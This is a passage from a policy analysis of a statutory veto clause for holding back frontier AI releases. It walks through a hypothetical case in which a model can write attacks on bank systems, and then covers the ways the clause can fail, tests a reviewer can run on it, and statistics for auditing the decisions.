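- **29 March:** The banks' regulator objects. It proposes starting with the eight banks that handle the most payments, which would scan only their own code, on the developer's computers. The safety body agrees but wants the developer to switch off the model's ability to write attacks. The regulator refuses, because banks want proof that a flaw is real before they interrupt payments to repair it.
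- **12 April:** The panel gives the eight banks access and lets them try attacks on isolated copies of their systems. It confirms the hold on the other 32 banks for 60 days.
- **19 April:** The panel publishes its decision without the technical details. The developer appeals, and the hold continues.
- **10 May:** The court dismisses the appeal because the panel considered the evidence and the narrower options.
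- **27 May:** The safety body repeats its tests. The eight banks have shared their findings with the companies that wrote the software, and only one of the six attacks still works. The safety body does not ask for a renewal.
- **11 June:** The hold expires, and the other 32 banks get the model.

The eight banks wait 12 days longer than the developer planned, and the other 32 wait 72 days longer. The panel still faces a hard choice, because criminals might attack one of the 32 during that time. But the clause produces an answer by a known date, and the delay gives the banks time to repair flaws that thieves could otherwise have used.

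The default still gave the developer and the banks' regulator some reason to stall, because all forty banks would have got the model if the panel had missed its 12 April deadline. That is why the panel can ignore late evidence.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, all forty banks would have received the model on 31 March, because no incident had occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have issued a provisional order on 22 March and kept it in force until 6 May at the latest, if it believed the risk was imminent and large enough. It could also have exempted the eight banks, but their regulator would have had no formal right to propose an exemption or take part in the hearing.

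### How the clause can fail

A veto clause that works on paper can still fail once people have reasons to misuse or avoid it. The warning signs below justify examining the files, but most also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the veto | The safety body publishes alarming test results but orders no holds | Developers repaired the models after early warnings |
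| The safety body uses it to win territory | Holds rely on harms outside the ministers' list, or concern faults another regulator already handles | The same fault creates an ordinary harm and a severe one |
| Industry or ministers capture the process | Holds end soon after private meetings, or large developers get better terms on similar test results | Large developers offered stronger safeguards |
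| The panel renews holds without new evidence | A renewal repeats the old reasons and test dates | New tests found the same danger, but the order does not mention them |
| People avoid it by relabelling | Developers call releases "previews" or "updates", or officials stop models under unrelated laws | The change really is minor, or the other law really applies |

Territorial disputes are hard to spot from a single case, because a safety body that wants more power can give the same reasons as one that is worried about danger. A reviewer could compare how often the body holds up products that already have a strong regulator with how often it holds up equally dangerous products that do not. If it mostly holds up the first group, it may care more about its position than about the danger.

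Capture can begin before a case reaches the panel. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still write a lenient report in the hope of winning the next contract. If a safety body relied on such reports, the reviewer should check whether evaluators who found serious faults kept their customers.

Officials and developers can both try to avoid a rule by relabelling what they do. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline, although officials were worried about misuse by anyone who could get around the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by covering any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still name a different ground, and a court would have to work out the real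 one. A developer could give a model to 5,000 "testers", or add a dangerous tool to a model that has already passed. The illustrative clause therefore covers new groups of users, but it should probably also cover cases where the developer adds a major tool or removes a safeguard.

### Tests for a reviewer

Before adoption, a reviewer can test the clause on the medical assistant, the trading agents and the financial chatbot, the three invented systems from earlier. For each system, the reviewer imagines four situations, making 12 cases in all: the safety body objects, the sector regulator objects, the two give conflicting orders, or each leaves the problem to the other. For every case, the text should show who decides, by what date and whether the system stays on sale until then. The reviewer should be able to point to the words that give each answer, since the drafter will not be there to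 explain the clause to officials in a dispute.

Lawyers can then test the clause by trying to abuse it. One represents a developer that wants to release a dangerous model, another a safety body that wants to stop everything, and a third a minister who wants to avoid blame. Each has a day to look for a way to get what their client wants without good evidence. If the developer's lawyer wins by withholding test results until the deadline, the default outcome at the deadline needs changing.

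As the last step before adoption, the officials who would use the power should test the clause in an exercise. The organisers give them an invented model, real deadlines and incomplete evidence, then introduce complications: the safety body and the sector regulator get different versions of a test report, a minister telephones the panel's chair, and a way around the model's safeguards appears online on a Friday evening. At set times, everyone writes down who they think is responsible for the next decision. If the answers differ, the clause is unclear, even if the officials eventually agree among themselves. Two panels should also decide the same case separately. If they reach opposite results for reasons that both fit the ministers' standard, the standard is too vague.

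An exercise is much better at finding faults in the procedure than at measuring how often the regulators are wrong. Suppose they examine ten dangerous models and miss two. That is a 20% miss rate, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

After adoption, the reviewer should publish these counts every year:

- notices, holds, and referrals to the panel, including those the parties settled;
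- days from notice to decision, with the median and the longest case;
- reversals by the panel, the courts and ministers, counted separately;
- renewals, and how many followed new tests.

Raw counts of reversals and average decision times can mislead. A panel may never reverse the safety body because that body decides well, or because the panel is too timid to disagree. A fall in the average decision time is a bad sign if the panel has started approving everything. To find false approvals, the reviewer can pay an outside team to retest a random sample of the models that the safety body let through. False refusals are harder to find, because people cannot use a model that stays off the market. The best available check is to retest held models later and see what happened in countries that allowed them.

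Cases will be rare because only a few companies make frontier models. If ten referrals produced no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the same level of confidence. The legislature should therefore give the reviewer access to the case files, including the secret ones, and set a date in the statute for the first full review.
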